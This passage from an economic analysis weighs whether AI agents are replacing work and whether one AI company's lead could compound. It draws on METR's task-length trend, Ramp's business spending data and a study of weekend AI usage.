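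If the trend lasted until November 2027, agents would be finishing tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. This is a strong argument against relying on the past cases, because no portal or voice assistant improved nearly as fast. But the tasks are mostly software ones, and somebody has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. METR also tests what agents can do, and doesn't measure what companies ask them to do.

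Ramp's spending data show that businesses use AI unevenly. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Those businesses spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business spends $16.32, about the price of one or two ordinary office software subscriptions. Where Ramp can identify the department, engineering makes up 72% of the spending.

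That pattern may be starting to change. Customer service and support rose from 0.8% of this spending in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because companies are using AI models to answer their customers. Kharazian doubts this alone will earn OpenAI and Anthropic a lot of money, since fast, cheap models are good enough for much of the work. Such use would still matter for the claim about replacement, which is about work, not profits.

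In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) tests how independently agents work by looking at which days businesses use AI. If agents worked around the clock, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity, and Sunday would have nearly 14% of it. Sunday's share of the text that businesses processed with AI fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of ordinary card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

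That conclusion is convincing about who starts the work, but less so about how much the agents do. If an engineer gives an agent a ten-hour task on Tuesday morning, it finishes that evening, and Sunday's share doesn't change. An agent that answers customers works when customers write, which may also be on weekdays. The fall since 2025 could mean that ordinary employees have begun to use AI more during the week, joining enthusiasts who also used it at weekends. Still, the data don't support the idea that companies already run large parts of their work without people.

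### Whether one company's lead could compound

Anthropic's use of Claude raises the possibility that the market could end with one winner after all. An AI company can use its agents to build its next model, which may then do even more of the work on the one after that. If this loop were strong enough, the company with the best agent could leave the others behind. None of the past cases can test this, because a company like Microsoft could not use Teams to write a much better version of Teams.

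For that to happen, the leader must improve faster than its rivals, not just stay a fixed time ahead of them. Suppose two companies both double the length of task their agents can finish every 3.6 months, and one is six months behind. The leader's agents can always finish tasks about 3.2 times as long as the rival's, but the gap stays at six months. Suppose instead that the two start with equally capable agents, and the leader's agents speed up its research so that its doubling time is three months. Its agents can finish tasks 1.6 times as long as the rival's after one year, 2.5 times as long after two and about ten times as long after five.

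Progress seems to have sped up. METR's original study in March 2025 found a doubling time of about seven months, twice the current estimate. AI that helps to build AI could be part of the reason, but AI companies have also spent far more money, and METR has changed its tasks. The acceleration doesn't show that one company is pulling ahead of the others, because METR's trend follows the best public models, whichever company makes them.

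Customers' payments suggest that leads have not compounded so far. OpenAI started with the best-known assistant and by far the most users. In January 2025, about one in 25 businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, but 15 months later more of them paid Anthropic than OpenAI. SpaceXAI is now growing quickly too. But Claude's share of Anthropic's code reached 90% only recently, so any compounding that began in 2026 might not yet have affected what customers buy. A company could also keep its best models for its own research.

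A lead in research would not automatically become a lead in the market either. Ramp describes the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents as minimal. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) also reports that the average price businesses paid for AI text fell 41% from its peak in March to $0.68 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of a word) by about September. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff because these were good enough. If most work does not need the best model, having the best model is not enough to capture most work.

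Memory could make customers more loyal, because the longer people use an agent that has one, such as one of OpenAI's dots, the more they would have to explain to a new agent. Kharazian has suggested that businesses may be trying out two suppliers before settling on one. If so, the overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers would begin to shrink, probably well before either company had most of the market. In October 2026, at least half of the businesses that paid for AI were still paying both companies.
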